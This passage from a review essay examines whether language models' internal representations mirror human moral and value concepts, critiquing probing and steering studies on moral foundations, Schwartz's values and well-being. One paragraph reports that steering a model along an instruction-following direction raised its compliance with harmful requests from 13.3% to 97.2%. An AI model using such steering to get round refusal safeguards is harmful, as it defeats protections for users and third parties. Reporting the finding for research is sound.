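Models from different developers also tend to resemble one another more as they improve. Among the 67 models in the reverse-dictionary study, those that predicted words accurately arranged concepts in similar ways, while the less accurate ones differed from one another. An earlier study, *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization* (Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard, 2023), compared the word vectors of 21 models with vectors from Wikidata, a large database of facts. Larger models generally matched the database better. With the best model, the right entry was among the 50 nearest, out of 4,000, for more than 60% of words, compared with about 1% by chance.

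In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that models' representations converge as the models improve because they are all approximating the same reality behind their data. The related natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that many kinds of learner will arrive at the same concepts. There is also some support for a common structure outside language models. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* found that people's similarity judgments in vision and in language converge, and that models based on language models predicted those judgments best.

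Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that convergence doesn't support such a strong conclusion. They draw on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's *disjunction problem*. Suppose a system produces the same internal pattern when it sees a dog and when it sees a horse in poor light. The pattern might represent dogs and sometimes be mistaken, or it might represent dogs-or-dimly-lit-horses and always be correct. If two systems both respond this way, their similarities match perfectly, but we can't tell from the match which of these the pattern represents.

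Philosophers who follow Ruth Millikan solve the problem by looking at the pattern's function. If its function is to help an animal deal with dogs, it represents dogs, and its response to the horse is an error. On Millikan's view, such functions come from evolution, and models didn't evolve. Landau and Keren prefer Nicholas Shea's version, in which a system can also acquire functions through learning and feedback. Whether a model's pattern represents DOG then depends on how the rest of the model uses it, which a comparison of similarities doesn't measure.

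Gröger and colleagues argued in 2026 that larger models are more likely to match by chance, much as a probe with enough dimensions can fit random labels. When they corrected for this, much of the reported convergence disappeared, though some agreement remained at a more local level. Shared training data could also explain the convergence, because most large language models learn from much the same parts of the web. Models can learn the same mistakes from the same text, so their agreement isn't evidence that the text is right.

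The best reply is to drop the claim that models converge on reality and defend a weaker one that Landau and Keren also mention, that models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their data. For text, that includes people and their concepts, so the weaker claim is enough to support using models as instruments for studying human concepts. Convergence on reality alone would be less useful here, since chess exists because people agreed on its rules, and a theory of lying has to fit what people count as a lie.

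*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* gives another reply, based on the conceptual role theory that Piantadosi and Hill defend. According to that theory, a model that reproduces the relations between concepts has reproduced much of their meaning, and no separate link to the world is needed to determine what its patterns represent.

This answers only part of Fodor's problem, because the evidence is mostly about similarity and conceptual roles are mostly about inference. Evidence that the model uses the same relations when it reasons would be more convincing. As with the LIE pattern, researchers could copy the representation of WHALE into a text about an unfamiliar animal and see whether the model concludes that the animal breathes air. If changing the representation changed only which word the model produced, the similarities would still help measure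 human judgments but would be poor evidence that the model has the concept.

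## A test case: is morality one thing or several?

Studies of everyday objects check models against what psychologists already know about people. Researchers studying value concepts have gone further. They have offered language models' internal representations as evidence about whether people's moral judgments rest on one concern or several distinct ones, which psychologists still disagree about.

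### Several foundations or one template

The anthropologist Richard Shweder interviewed people in Chicago and Brahmins in India about right and wrong. As Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues recount in *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* (2022), both groups condemned unjustified violence, but only the Brahmins condemned a son who ate chicken soon after his father's death, explaining that this polluted the soul and defiled the body.

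Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt and others developed partly from this work, holds that people are born prepared to moralise at least five kinds of concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (also called purity). Some versions add liberty. In this theory, care and fairness are *individualizing* foundations because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity are *binding* foundations because they protect groups. According to *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (2026), most people endorse care and fairness strongly, while the binding foundations matter more to conservatives, religious people and members of collectivist cultures.

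The best-known evidence for the theory comes from people's responses to a story Haidt told them about a brother and sister who have safe, consensual sex. People who condemned it gave reasons, and the experimenter pointed out that the story ruled each one out. For example, if they mentioned the risk of deformed children, the experimenter reminded them that the siblings used contraception. Eventually people ran out of reasons, which Haidt took to show that reasoning about harm had never been behind their judgment.

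The rival view is that all moral judgments are based on harm. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) proposed that people judge every wrong by comparing it with one mental template, in which someone intentionally makes someone else suffer. Schein and Gray (2018), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, illustrate this with a sentence about a man who "gished" a little girl, who cried. The word is made up, but people still think he did something wrong. In their theory, people condemn an act to the extent that it breaks a norm, provokes negative feeling and seems to harm someone. An adult who spits in his own soup before eating it meets the first two conditions, but people don't consider this immoral in the way they consider cruelty immoral, because there is no victim.

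In this theory, harm means perceived harm, so it varies between cultures. Some of Shweder's Brahmins thought that eating the chicken would stop the father's soul from reaching the afterlife, which is a serious harm if you believe it. Schein and Gray accept that people moralise loyalty and purity, but they deny that separate mental mechanisms produce those judgments.

In *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, a post on the blog of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Schein and Gray claimed to have disconfirmed Moral Foundations Theory on its own terms. The society also published a reply by Haidt, Jesse Graham and Peter Ditto, who accused them of testing a caricature of the theory. Under the theory, they wrote, the mind is partly organised before experience, so that five or more kinds of concern are likely to become moral ones as a child grows up, but the foundations need not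 be sealed-off modules. They also objected that harm theorists promise to show that *all* morality reduces to harm but test only whether harm is *central*, which nobody disputes.

Haidt and his colleagues agree with the other side that harm is the most common moral concern, at least in the West, and that people who see a victimless wrong tend to imagine a victim. The two sides disagree about whether someone who condemns an impure or disloyal act does so *because* she perceives harm in it. Evidence from language models is useful here only if it bears on this question.

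### Directions for five foundations

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for the five foundations in the base and post-trained versions of seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They started with a standard set of one-sentence vignettes written by psychologists. One vignette, about a girl who laughs when another student forgets her lines in a play, describes a violation of care. They then used GPT-5 mini to write more in the same style, until each foundation had a little over 200 vignettes. A further category described breaches of social convention that aren't moral wrongs.

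For each foundation, the researchers computed a difference-of-means direction at every layer by subtracting the average activation for breaches of convention from the average for violations of that foundation. They then measured how far along each direction a separate set of Reddit posts fell, which people had labelled by foundation. Their measure of separation is roughly how far one group's scores would have to shift to match the other's, in standard deviations. In the base models, posts about a foundation differed from the non-moral comparison posts by between 0.16 and 0.71.

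If both groups have the same bell-shaped spread and lie $d$ standard deviations apart, the chance that a random moral post scores higher than a random comparison post is

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A separation of 0.16 gives about 0.55, barely better than a coin toss, and 0.71 gives about 0.69. Yu and colleagues also report values above 0.55 in every case. The separation is real, but the groups overlap heavily, and these figures come from whichever layer separated the posts best.

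These numbers also don't show that the foundations are distinct from *one another*, because each test compares a foundation with non-moral text. A model with a single direction for wrongdoing could pass all five tests. The direct comparisons between foundations, in an appendix, fit the theory poorly. Loyalty and authority were between 0.06 and 0.27 apart in all 14 models, so a direction for telling them apart would correctly order a random pair of posts only about 52% to 58% of the time. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, although the theory groups it with care. In 12 models, sanctity was far from every other foundation, including the other binding ones.

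Even so, the paper's introduction and conclusion present the separate directions as "computational support" for pluralism over accounts based on harm alone. The appendix, however, warns against reading the arrangement of the foundations as a direct test of Moral Foundations Theory, and suggests that training models to be compliant may have pushed fairness, loyalty and authority together. The paper also says it remains unclear how its results relate to Schein and Gray's theory.

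All five directions separated posts in the base models, so the models learned the relevant distinctions from predicting text. Post-training then increased the separation for care by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B and for sanctity by 0.25 in Mistral-7B, but reduced it for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B. A researcher who studied only post-trained models could therefore mistake the effect of a developer's training choices for a fact about human morality.

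### What the steering result adds

Yu and colleagues also steered the models along each direction while having them answer a questionnaire on which people rate moral statements from 1 to 5. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for the matching foundation rose and fell almost in proportion to steering strength.

The test was easy to pass, so the result is weaker evidence than it may seem that the models use five separate concepts. Almost any smooth quantity changes in proportion to a small enough push, so most directions should produce a straight-line response. About half of all random directions would push the score upwards. The researchers also tried every layer and kept the best one, and with dozens of layers, a random direction would probably pass in at least one. The size of the effects would be more informative if the researchers had put random directions through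 the same search.

The 68 successes are also based only on the score for the foundation being steered towards. If steering towards care raised the loyalty and sanctity scores just as much, each foundation would still pass, although the models would be using one general sense of wrongness. This could happen because all five directions are computed by subtracting the same average, the one for breaches of convention, so adding any of them includes the same push away from convention.

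In a further test, the researchers steered models along the difference between care and authority. Steering toward care should make a model's answers more liberal, and steering toward authority should make them more conservative. On a single question about political views, the answers moved as predicted in only 4 of the 14 models. Post-trained models often avoid stating political views, so this failure isn't strong evidence against the theory either.

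### Six probes and what they have in common

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, compared the foundations with one another more directly, using three small base models from the OLMo family. This study included liberty, making six foundations. Each foundation had 40 moral sentences, each paired with a neutral sentence of similar length, structure and topic. For each foundation, a linear probe learned to separate the moral sentences from the neutral ones. The main result was the set of cosines between the six probe directions.

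In OLMo-2 1B, the average cosine between the probes' directions was about 0.26 in the middle and later layers. A single shared direction for "this is about morality" would have given cosines near 1, so the directions were mostly different but had something in common. Reblitz-Richardson calls this pattern *integration*.

To find out whether 0.26 is high, Reblitz-Richardson built probes in the same way for six non-moral concepts (sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic). Their average cosine was 0.013. In a third version, these six concepts shared one set of neutral sentences instead of having their own twins, and the average rose to 0.53.

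Simple geometry explains most of that jump. Let $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ be the average activations for two unrelated concepts and $\mathbf{n}$ the average for the shared neutral sentences, and suppose all three have length 1 and are at right angles. Then

$$\cos(\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{n},\,\mathbf{b}-\mathbf{n}) = \frac{\mathbf{n}\cdot\mathbf{n}}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2}} = 0.5$$

So two unrelated concepts look fairly similar if researchers subtract the same baseline from both. The neutral twins avoid this problem, which makes the 0.26 more credible. As a replication, the study also recomputed the directions from 30 of the psychologists' original vignettes and reported average cosines of 0.42 to 0.62. But this version used a shared neutral baseline, which could account for most of the similarity.

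A more troubling result of the same check is that the two sets of sentences gave nearly perpendicular directions for the same foundation, with cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21. Those values are well above chance in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and five vignettes per foundation give a noisy estimate. Still, the "care" direction evidently depends a lot on which sentences about care a researcher uses.

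OLMo-2 1B learned the common part from text, quite early in training. In its early snapshots, the average cosine rose from 0.06 before any training to 0.34 by step 5,000, then slowly fell to 0.29 by step 36,000.

### Do the foundations fall into two groups?

Moral Foundations Theory predicts that individualizing foundations resemble one another more than they resemble binding ones. At one middle layer of OLMo-2 1B, the average cosine similarity was 0.265 for pairs of foundations in the same group and 0.260 for pairs in different groups. The other layers were similar, and no layer of any of the three models showed the predicted grouping.

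But this test could not have succeeded by the usual standard. There are only ten ways to divide six things into two groups of three, so the predicted division had a one in ten chance of ranking first by luck, and researchers normally require less than one in twenty. The result is still a little discouraging for the theory, because the predicted division never ranked higher than third in the three models. However, human data also weaken the prediction. Yu and colleagues cite research showing that people's answers to moral questionnaires don't divide into these two groups consistently across cultures.

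Reblitz-Richardson also emphasises that care and sanctity fell into the same cluster at 10 of 16 layers of OLMo-2 1B, and suggests this is because both are about protecting something vulnerable. But in all three of the paper's similarity tables for that model, care and sanctity are less alike than the average pair. A clustering program must assign every item to a cluster, so it may be pairing two outliers. That would fit Yu and colleagues' finding that care and sanctity both lie somewhat apart from a tighter group of fairness, loyalty and authority.

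The most similar pairs in the later layers were loyalty with authority (0.415 at the last layer) and liberty with authority (0.393). The second pairing is odd if the directions represent moral concerns, because people who care about liberty often distrust authority. It makes more sense if the directions partly represent what a sentence is about, since stories of oppression and stories of disobedience both involve someone in charge.

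### Why separate directions don't favour pluralism

Schein and Gray compare moral foundations to musical genres. People can tell jazz from country without having a separate sense of hearing for each. On their theory, betrayal and impurity are different kinds of perceived harm, and a model that learned from human writing would have to distinguish them to predict the next word. Harm theorists should therefore expect separate directions just as much as Haidt does.

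Suppose an activation has only three numbers, which track how much harm an act seems to do, how much it concerns the body, and how much it concerns a group. Impure acts average (3, 5, 0), disloyal acts average (3, 0, 5), and neutral acts average zero. The two directions have a cosine of

$$\frac{3\times 3 + 5\times 0 + 0\times 5}{\sqrt{34}\,\sqrt{34}} = \frac{9}{34} \approx 0.26$$

which happens to equal the average that Reblitz-Richardson found. Now suppose the model's condemnation of an act depends *only* on the first number, exactly as the harm theory says. A probe can still tell impure acts from disloyal ones, and steering along either direction still makes the model condemn more.

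The same numbers also fit Moral Foundations Theory. If the first number tracks how emotional the text is, and condemnation depends on the second and third numbers, every cosine stays the same, every probe works equally well, and steering still increases condemnation. The two theories differ on which numbers the judgment depends on, and neither study measured that.

The likelihood ratio for separate directions is therefore close to 1. Separate directions would be evidence against a theory on which people couldn't distinguish betrayal from cruelty, which nobody holds. The neutral twins don't change this much, because they remove only part of the difference in topic. A disobedient employee and her obedient twin both have a boss, but the difference between disobeying and betraying remains, and the harm theory also predicts that difference.

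Haidt, Graham and Ditto defend a version of Moral Foundations Theory that is about how the mind is organised *before* experience. Language models are also poor evidence for this claim. A model starts with random weights and learns from text written mostly by adults, so its final structure can't show what a child is born prepared to learn.

### Labels that carry the theory

Separate directions are also easy to find when the examples have been sorted in advance. The psychologists who wrote the original vignettes published how many people assigned each one to the intended foundation, and Reblitz-Richardson used the five clearest for each foundation. For the new vignettes about emotional cruelty, Yu and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to leave out authority roles and conflicts between groups, which kept care separate from authority and loyalty. They also discarded any Reddit post with more than one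 label. These choices make the measurements cleaner, but they exclude posts in which someone feels both betrayed and hurt, which is where the foundations might overlap.

Using language models to write the sentences adds to the problem. GPT-5 mini wrote most of the vignettes in one study, and Claude wrote all the sentence pairs in the other. Both models were presumably trained on a lot of text about Moral Foundations Theory, so what they produce as a typical sanctity violation may come partly from psychologists' own examples. Human checks only partly address this. Yu and colleagues found that people rated the original and new vignettes about equally wrong, but vignettes with the same rating can still differ in how closely they follow textbook examples.

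The labels for SAE features show the same influence. Yu and colleagues took the features closest to each foundation's direction and had GPT-5.1 describe the texts that activated them and assign each feature to one of the five foundations or to none. One feature for the strength and quality of scientific evidence was labeled "fairness", and one for job titles containing "assistant" was labeled "authority". Experts reviewed the labels and corrected about 8% of the interpretations, but they had no option such as "perceived harm to a group", though a harm theorist could sort the same features by who is harmed.

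In *Do Large GPT Models Discover Moral Dimensions in Language Representations?*, Fitz (2023) built a fairness direction for GPT-3.5's sentence vectors by adding and subtracting sentences such as "it was joyous" and "it was harmful". He used that direction to group the vectors, found separate regions for fair and unfair acts, and concluded that the model had developed a moral dimension. But he had chosen the direction to capture that division. His method also made harm part of fairness by definition, which is what Haidt and his critics disagree about.

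The probes' directions still seem to reflect real differences between the sentences, since the probes worked on sentences they hadn't seen, although each was tested on only 16. But probes would presumably also work if a researcher sorted wrongs by whether they happen at home, at work or in the street, and that wouldn't show that people have a separate moral sense for each place.

### Looking without labels

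One way to avoid this is to group the activations without using the foundation labels. Reblitz-Richardson did this with OLMo-2 7B's activations for the moral sentences, using two standard clustering methods, and measured how well the groups matched the foundations. The measure, *adjusted mutual information*, is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one. The best score at any layer was 0.032.

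So the activations contain enough information to recover the foundations, but they differ mainly in other ways. The sentences also vary in subject, grammar, length and tone, and a clustering program groups them by whatever varies most. The clusters themselves were also weak, so they may not correspond to anything in particular.

This result counts against the idea that models "naturally" divide morality into five or six parts. It doesn't support the harm theory, though, because a clustering program might also fail to group sentences by how much harm they describe. Reblitz-Richardson didn't test this. If the activations grouped clearly by harm but not by foundation, that would be at least some evidence for Schein and Gray.

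### What the common part could be

The average cosine of 0.26 is compatible with both theories. All six sets of sentences describe wrongdoing, so we would expect the directions to share something on either theory. The common part could be perceived harm, as the harm theory suggests, but Haidt and his colleagues don't claim that the foundations have nothing in common.

The common part may not be moral. Sentences about cruelty, betrayal and defilement are more upsetting than their neutral counterparts, and Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the study didn't control for this. The non-moral probes don't make up for the missing control, because only one of the six, sentiment, concerned emotion. There is no reason to expect grammaticality and tense to share a direction, so their low cosine similarity doesn't show what six upsetting but non-moral topics would have in common. A better comparison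 would use sentences about illness, accidents, bad weather, lost matches, dead pets and failed exams, each with a neutral counterpart. If those directions were about as similar to one another as the moral ones are, and pointed the same way as the moral ones, the common part would be emotional charge.

Yu and colleagues checked the tone of their vignettes with a program that scores how positive or negative the words are. Compared with breaches of convention, loyalty vignettes were more positive and authority vignettes were more negative, so a single scale from pleasant to unpleasant words can't explain all their directions. But the program would miss a painful betrayal described in cheerful words.

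Separating emotion from harm is hard with people too. *The Affective Harm Account (AHA) of Moral Judgment* (Gray, MacCormack and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes perceived harm from both bodily gut feelings and affective judgments, such as how disgusting something is. A model trained on text has no gut feelings, but it can learn which acts people call disgusting. A direction that mixes perceived harm with disgust would fit almost any theory of moral judgment.

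Oddness is another possible confound, especially for sanctity. In their review of purity research, Gray and colleagues found about nine different understandings of purity, from respecting God to not eating gross things. They argue that these mainly share the absence of obvious harm to another person, and that many of the acts psychologists use as examples, such as selling one's soul or pouring urine over oneself, are simply strange. Sanctity might therefore be distinct in a model's representations because its vocabulary and situations are rare, which would make the distinction weak evidence that people have a separate moral mechanism for it.

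### Dilemmas

Reblitz-Richardson also looked at cases where two foundations conflict, such as a nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because the proper procedure would take hours. Claude wrote 20 such dilemmas for each of the 15 pairs of foundations. For each pair, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe to separate the dilemmas from neutral counterparts, then measured how much of the probe's direction lay in the plane spanned by the two foundations' directions, using the squared length of its projection onto that plane.

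The average was 11.8%, compared with 4.4% for planes of foundations that the dilemma didn't involve. The two foundations contributed about equally. Dilemmas that shared a foundation also had more similar directions than those that didn't (0.273 against 0.196). Reblitz-Richardson interprets the remaining 88% as a representation of moral conflict itself, before any decision about what to do.

That reading goes beyond the evidence. The paper suggests that the gap between dilemma and foundation directions comes largely from style, because the dilemmas are little stories while the other sentences are plain statements. Equal contributions also don't show that the model weighs two moral claims against each other, since a sentence about a nurse, a patient and a rule contains material typical of both foundations however the model evaluates her choice. And a harm theorist can describe that choice as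 one between harm to the patient now and harm to other patients if nurses ignore procedures, so the probe results for the dilemmas would be the same on either theory.

### A test on which the theories disagree

A good test would determine whether condemning an impure act depends on seeing harm in it. Psychologists have trouble testing this because they can't remove a person's perception of harm. Haidt's experimenter tried to argue people out of seeing harm, but Schein and Gray cite evidence that people still see considerable harm in supposedly harmless wrongs. Historical examples don't settle the question either, because under both theories harm can turn a habit into a wrong. *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm* points out, for example, that smoking became a moral issue once people knew that second-hand smoke harms children.

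*The Interplay Between Absolute Language and Moral Reasoning on Endorsement of Moral Foundations* describes two studies of people that come closer. They tested whether the effect of absolute language on people's endorsement of the foundations depended on their scores on a measure of rule-based moral reasoning, which mostly concerns harm. If harm underlies every foundation, the effect should have depended on those scores for all of them, but it did so only for the individualizing ones. This favours Moral Foundations Theory, provided that the reasoning measure captures sensitivity to harm.

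With a model, researchers can try to remove perceived harm directly from its representations. They could first ask people to rate a few hundred acts for how harmful, upsetting, strange and wrong they are, without sorting the acts by foundation. They would then write pairs of stories that differ only in whether anyone gets hurt. For example, a man might shove a stranger who breaks a wrist in one story and keeps his balance in the other. Researchers could use these pairs to find a direction for harm in the model's representations, without using any stories about purity, loyalty or authority.

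Researchers could next erase that direction in a base model while it reads about impure acts and cruel ones, and measure how its predictions of people's verdicts change. If people condemn impurity because they perceive harm in it, predicted condemnation should fall sharply for both. If they condemn impurity for its own sake, predicted condemnation should fall for cruelty but change little for impurity. The researchers would need to check that erasing the direction lowered the model's predictions of how much harm people see in the impure acts. They would also need to erase random directions and a direction for upsetting events, to test whether the effect is specific to harm.

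The result would be lopsided evidence, because people often defend their moral views in public by pointing to harm. Schein and Gray quote a nineteenth-century doctor who claimed that masturbation had done more damage to humanity than plague, war or smallpox. Haidt thinks people make up such justifications after they have already judged. Even if he is right, a model trained on these claims would learn to connect impurity with harm, so a sharp fall in condemnation would be fairly likely on both theories.

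Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sharp fall has a probability of 0.8 if the harm theory is true and 0.5 if Moral Foundations Theory is true. If the fall happens, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 in favour of the harm theory. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 in favour of Moral Foundations Theory. Neither result would settle the dispute, but either would be more informative than another demonstration that the foundations have separate directions. It would also be worth asking people about the acts that the model still predicted they would condemn.

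## Other value concepts: basic values, well-being, and good and bad

The rival theories of moral foundations predict much the same activations, so the foundations are a poor test of whether models capture human value concepts. A better test needs a theory whose predictions about how the concepts are arranged could turn out to be wrong. The social psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed such a theory in 1992. It covers what people want from life, so it includes pleasure and success as well as concern for others.

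### Schwartz's circle

The theory has ten basic values in four groups:

| Group | Value | What someone who holds it cares about |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | the welfare of all people and of nature |
| | Benevolence | the welfare of people close to them |
| Conservation | Conformity | not upsetting others or breaking social norms |
| | Tradition | the customs of their culture or religion |
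| | Security | safety and stability |
| Self-enhancement | Power | status and control over people and resources |
| | Achievement | success by social standards |
| Openness to change | Hedonism (partly self-enhancement) | pleasure |
| | Stimulation | novelty and challenge |
| | Self-direction | thinking and acting independently |

From top to bottom, the table lists the values in roughly their order around a circle, with self-direction next to universalism. Neighbouring values are compatible. For example, someone who works for a promotion usually gains status too. Opposite values conflict, as when someone gives up security for self-direction by leaving a steady job to start a business. The circle summarises how people's priorities differ. Those who rate one value as very important tend to rate its neighbours highly and its opposites lower. If a model has a direction for each value, neighbouring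 values' directions should therefore have high cosine similarity, and opposite values' directions low or negative similarity.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, compared the ten directions in Llama-2-7B-chat. They asked GPT-4o for examples for and against each value, but its examples of security were mostly about computers and money. The 25 most frequent words in the examples for security and the 25 most frequent in the examples against it had only three words in common. So they had GPT-4o rewrite each positive example with the same scene but with characters who act on the opposite value, which raised the number of shared words to 17. They then trained a linear probe on these pairs to get a direction for each value.

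At a middle layer, values in the same group tended to have similar directions, as the theory predicts. But some opposed values, such as security and self-direction, also had similar directions. Jin and colleagues conclude that the model has partly learned how human values are related, but represents some of them in ways that conflict with how people understand them.

### Opposites that point the same way

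The similar directions could mean that the model doesn't represent the conflict between security and self-direction, or they could reflect a shared topic. Opposites often occur in the same contexts, as "hot" and "cold" do, and someone thinking of leaving a steady job will think about both security and independence. The rewritten pairs reduce this problem but don't remove it. When Jin and colleagues checked which words the security direction made more likely in a newer Llama model, the list included "Installing" as well as "security", so the direction may still partly reflect computer security.

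There is another possibility, which is that all ten directions share something like approval. All ten are things that people value. If each positive example shows someone acting on a value and each negative example shows them doing the reverse, the positive examples may simply sound more admirable. Suppose that each direction is the sum of a position on a perfect circle, with length 1, and a common part of length $g$ at right angles to the circle. Two values separated by an angle $\theta$ then have a cosine of

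$$\frac{\cos\theta + g^2}{1+g^2}$$

If $g$ is 1.5, neighbours 36 degrees apart have a cosine of 0.94 and exact opposites have a cosine of 0.38, so opposed values appear to point the same way even though the circle is intact. Subtracting the average of the ten directions removes the common part and returns the cosine of opposites to −1. Psychologists often correct answers to Schwartz's questionnaires in a similar way, by subtracting each person's average rating, because some people rate everything as important.

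The uncorrected cosines are therefore weak evidence of confusion. A more direct test would be to steer the model towards security and see whether it becomes less likely to predict that a character will quit her job. If it doesn't, the model fails to capture part of what makes the two values opposites.

### Default and prompted values

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, obtained value directions in a different way and found a clearer circle. They had models answer 26,334 questions that real users had asked chatbots. The models answered each question twice, once by default and once when instructed to prioritise a particular value. GPT-4o-mini judged which answers expressed the value, and the researchers used the difference of means to get a default direction and a prompted direction for each value. They then split each pair of directions into a part the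 two shared and a part on which they differed.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the shared parts were arranged roughly in Schwartz's circle, unlike the differences. The researchers plotted the shared parts using principal component analysis, which normally subtracts the average first. This may explain why they found the circle while Jin and colleagues found only part of it, although the two studies also used different models and examples.

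The fit to Schwartz's theory had an $R^2$ of about 0.6 to 0.7 for the four groups, where 1 is perfect. If each group counts as one point, this is not far above the average of about 0.5 for four points placed at random, because the method can rotate, flip and rescale the points to fit the corners of a square. The fit for all ten values is better evidence, since it was closer than random arrangements would explain. But the labels could have produced some of that fit. An answer about helping strangers may be labelled as both benevolence and universalism, and if many answers have both labels, the averages for the two values will be similar whatever the model has learned.

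The differences between the default and prompted directions were similar for all ten values, with an average cosine of 0.476. They had little to do with the values themselves and seem to reflect obedience to instructions. When the researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B along the average of these differences, its rate of complying with harmful requests on one benchmark rose from 13.3% to 97.2%. A value direction found by telling a model to hold the value will therefore also include a good deal of obedience.

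A different problem with default answers is that they reflect post-training. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared survey answers from 106 models with those of about 95,000 people on Schwartz's ten values. Most models differed more from the nearest country than the two most different countries did from each other. The leading models also clustered closely, which the researchers attribute to training that makes models stable and controllable.

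That finding is about which values models put first, and a model can have unusual priorities and still have ordinary concepts. A monk and a banker may agree about what power is even if only the banker wants it. So the finding doesn't count against the fourth premise, but it is a good reason not to treat a model's default answers as a survey of human priorities.

### From descriptions to events and decisions

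Someone who has the concept COURAGE can explain what courage is, recognise it in a story that never uses the word, and consider it when deciding what to do. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) looked for all three abilities in six open models. They used their own list of ten values, which includes equality, integrity, curiosity and patriotism, but also satiety and rest.

For each value, GPT-4o wrote 400 sentences about it and 400 about unrelated things. The researchers collected a short explanation of every sentence, and GPT-4o scored each word in the explanations from 0 to 6 for how strongly it brought the value to mind. They trained a linear probe to predict these scores from a model's activations, then applied the probe to descriptions of events and to written reasoning about decisions. For example, a probe for curiosity should detect that value in one story where children find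 a hidden diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it.

In all six models, probes scored texts about the value they were trained to detect higher than texts about other values. This is better evidence than the separate directions for moral foundations, because the probes were trained on abstract explanations and still worked on stories. A probe that had learned only how people write definitions would have failed on the stories. Some of the success could still come from topic, since explanations of patriotism and stories about patriots both mention countries.

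The study also didn't compare the probes with human judgments. GPT-4o wrote some of the test stories and scored the training words, and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 provided the outside check on the probes. Agreement among models that share so much training text can't replace human ratings.

Steering a model along a value direction changed whether it judged an event relevant to the value and which of two actions it chose, but had no clear effect on whether it judged an abstract explanation relevant. Zhang, Kang and colleagues suggest that abstract concepts act as stable anchors, but they also note that the model was already nearly certain about most of the explanations. Steering that raises a probability from 50% to 73% would raise one of 99% only to 99.6%. The researchers had removed events and decisions on which the model was nearly certain, but not explanations, so that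 near-certainty may account for the whole difference. Repeating the test with ambiguous explanations would show whether abstract concepts are harder to shift.

### Well-being and pleasure

In an early study, *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and Emmons (2023) looked for well-being without training a probe on examples of it. They used pairs of short scenarios, such as buying a toothbrush with soft bristles and buying one that hurts your gums. People had judged which scenario was more pleasant. The researchers turned the scenarios into vectors with an OpenAI embedding model and found the single direction along which the data varied most. They used the human judgments only to decide which end of that direction was pleasant.

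That direction identified the more pleasant scenario 73.7% of the time, compared with 74.6% for BERT-large, an older model trained on all the labelled examples, and 50% for guessing. This suggests that pleasantness is a prominent part of what such models learn from text. However, 73.7% was the best result from many combinations of model and prompt, and several prompts included an explicit question about which scenario was more pleasant, which could have made pleasantness more prominent.

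Pleasantness may also be only part of well-being. Suppose a man enjoys his life because he doesn't know that his wife and friends secretly despise him. Many philosophers would deny that his life is going well, but hedonists, who think well-being consists of pleasure, would disagree. The direction could do equally well on toothbrushes whichever side is right about the concept WELL-BEING.

Models may also fail to distinguish pleasantness from moral goodness. In *Value as Semantic Embedding*, Leshinskaya and Chakroff tried to extract the two separately from GPT-3.5's embeddings. Each was distinct from an unrelated control attribute, but the two overlapped heavily with each other. "Winning the lottery" received a high moral value, and "losing my wallet" a low one.

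People don't think it is wrong to lose a wallet, so this is a mismatch with the human concept, at least for that model and method. It may have arisen because words such as "good", "terrible" and "wonderful" describe both experiences and acts, and a direction built from too few examples could easily combine the two uses. The best cases for separating them pair a pleasant experience with a wrong act, such as enjoying a holiday paid for with stolen money, or an unpleasant experience with a right act, such as feeling miserable while owning up to the theft. The confession should score higher than the holiday on a direction for moral goodness.

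### Do ethical features stand out?

Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, gave one model 54 moral prompts and used an automated tool to list the most active neurons, with a description of what each responds to. Only about 5% had descriptions connected with ethics. If models had a distinct faculty for moral judgment, such neurons might have been more prominent.

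The highest-ranked ethical neuron was typically third on the list in versions of the trolley problem, where the model must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save five, and ninth in the other prompts. If 5% of neurons were ethical and the order were random, the first would typically be about fourteenth, so ninth is only a little better than chance.

Dasdan and colleagues suggest that ethical neurons rank higher when a prompt poses a concrete choice about harming identifiable people. But the trolley problem is one of the most famous examples in ethics, so the model may have learned to connect trolleys with ethics textbooks. An unfamiliar dilemma with the same structure would help separate these explanations. The study also had no non-moral prompts for comparison. The researchers point out that a small share of ethical neurons doesn't show that ethics plays a small role, because neurons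 with other descriptions could carry out the moral reasoning together.

A single measure of how important a virtue is to a model could mislead, as it could with GPT-3's judgments about reptiles and tools. *Virtue Semantics*, a 2025 study of Llama-3, Gemini and GPT-4, measured this importance in several ways, and all the models gave at least some inconsistent results. Even for the most consistent model, the combined measure didn't neatly predict its choices in simple dilemmas. People can be inconsistent too, so researchers would need to try the same measures on people before treating these results as a difference between people and models.

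### Seven values in 16 languages

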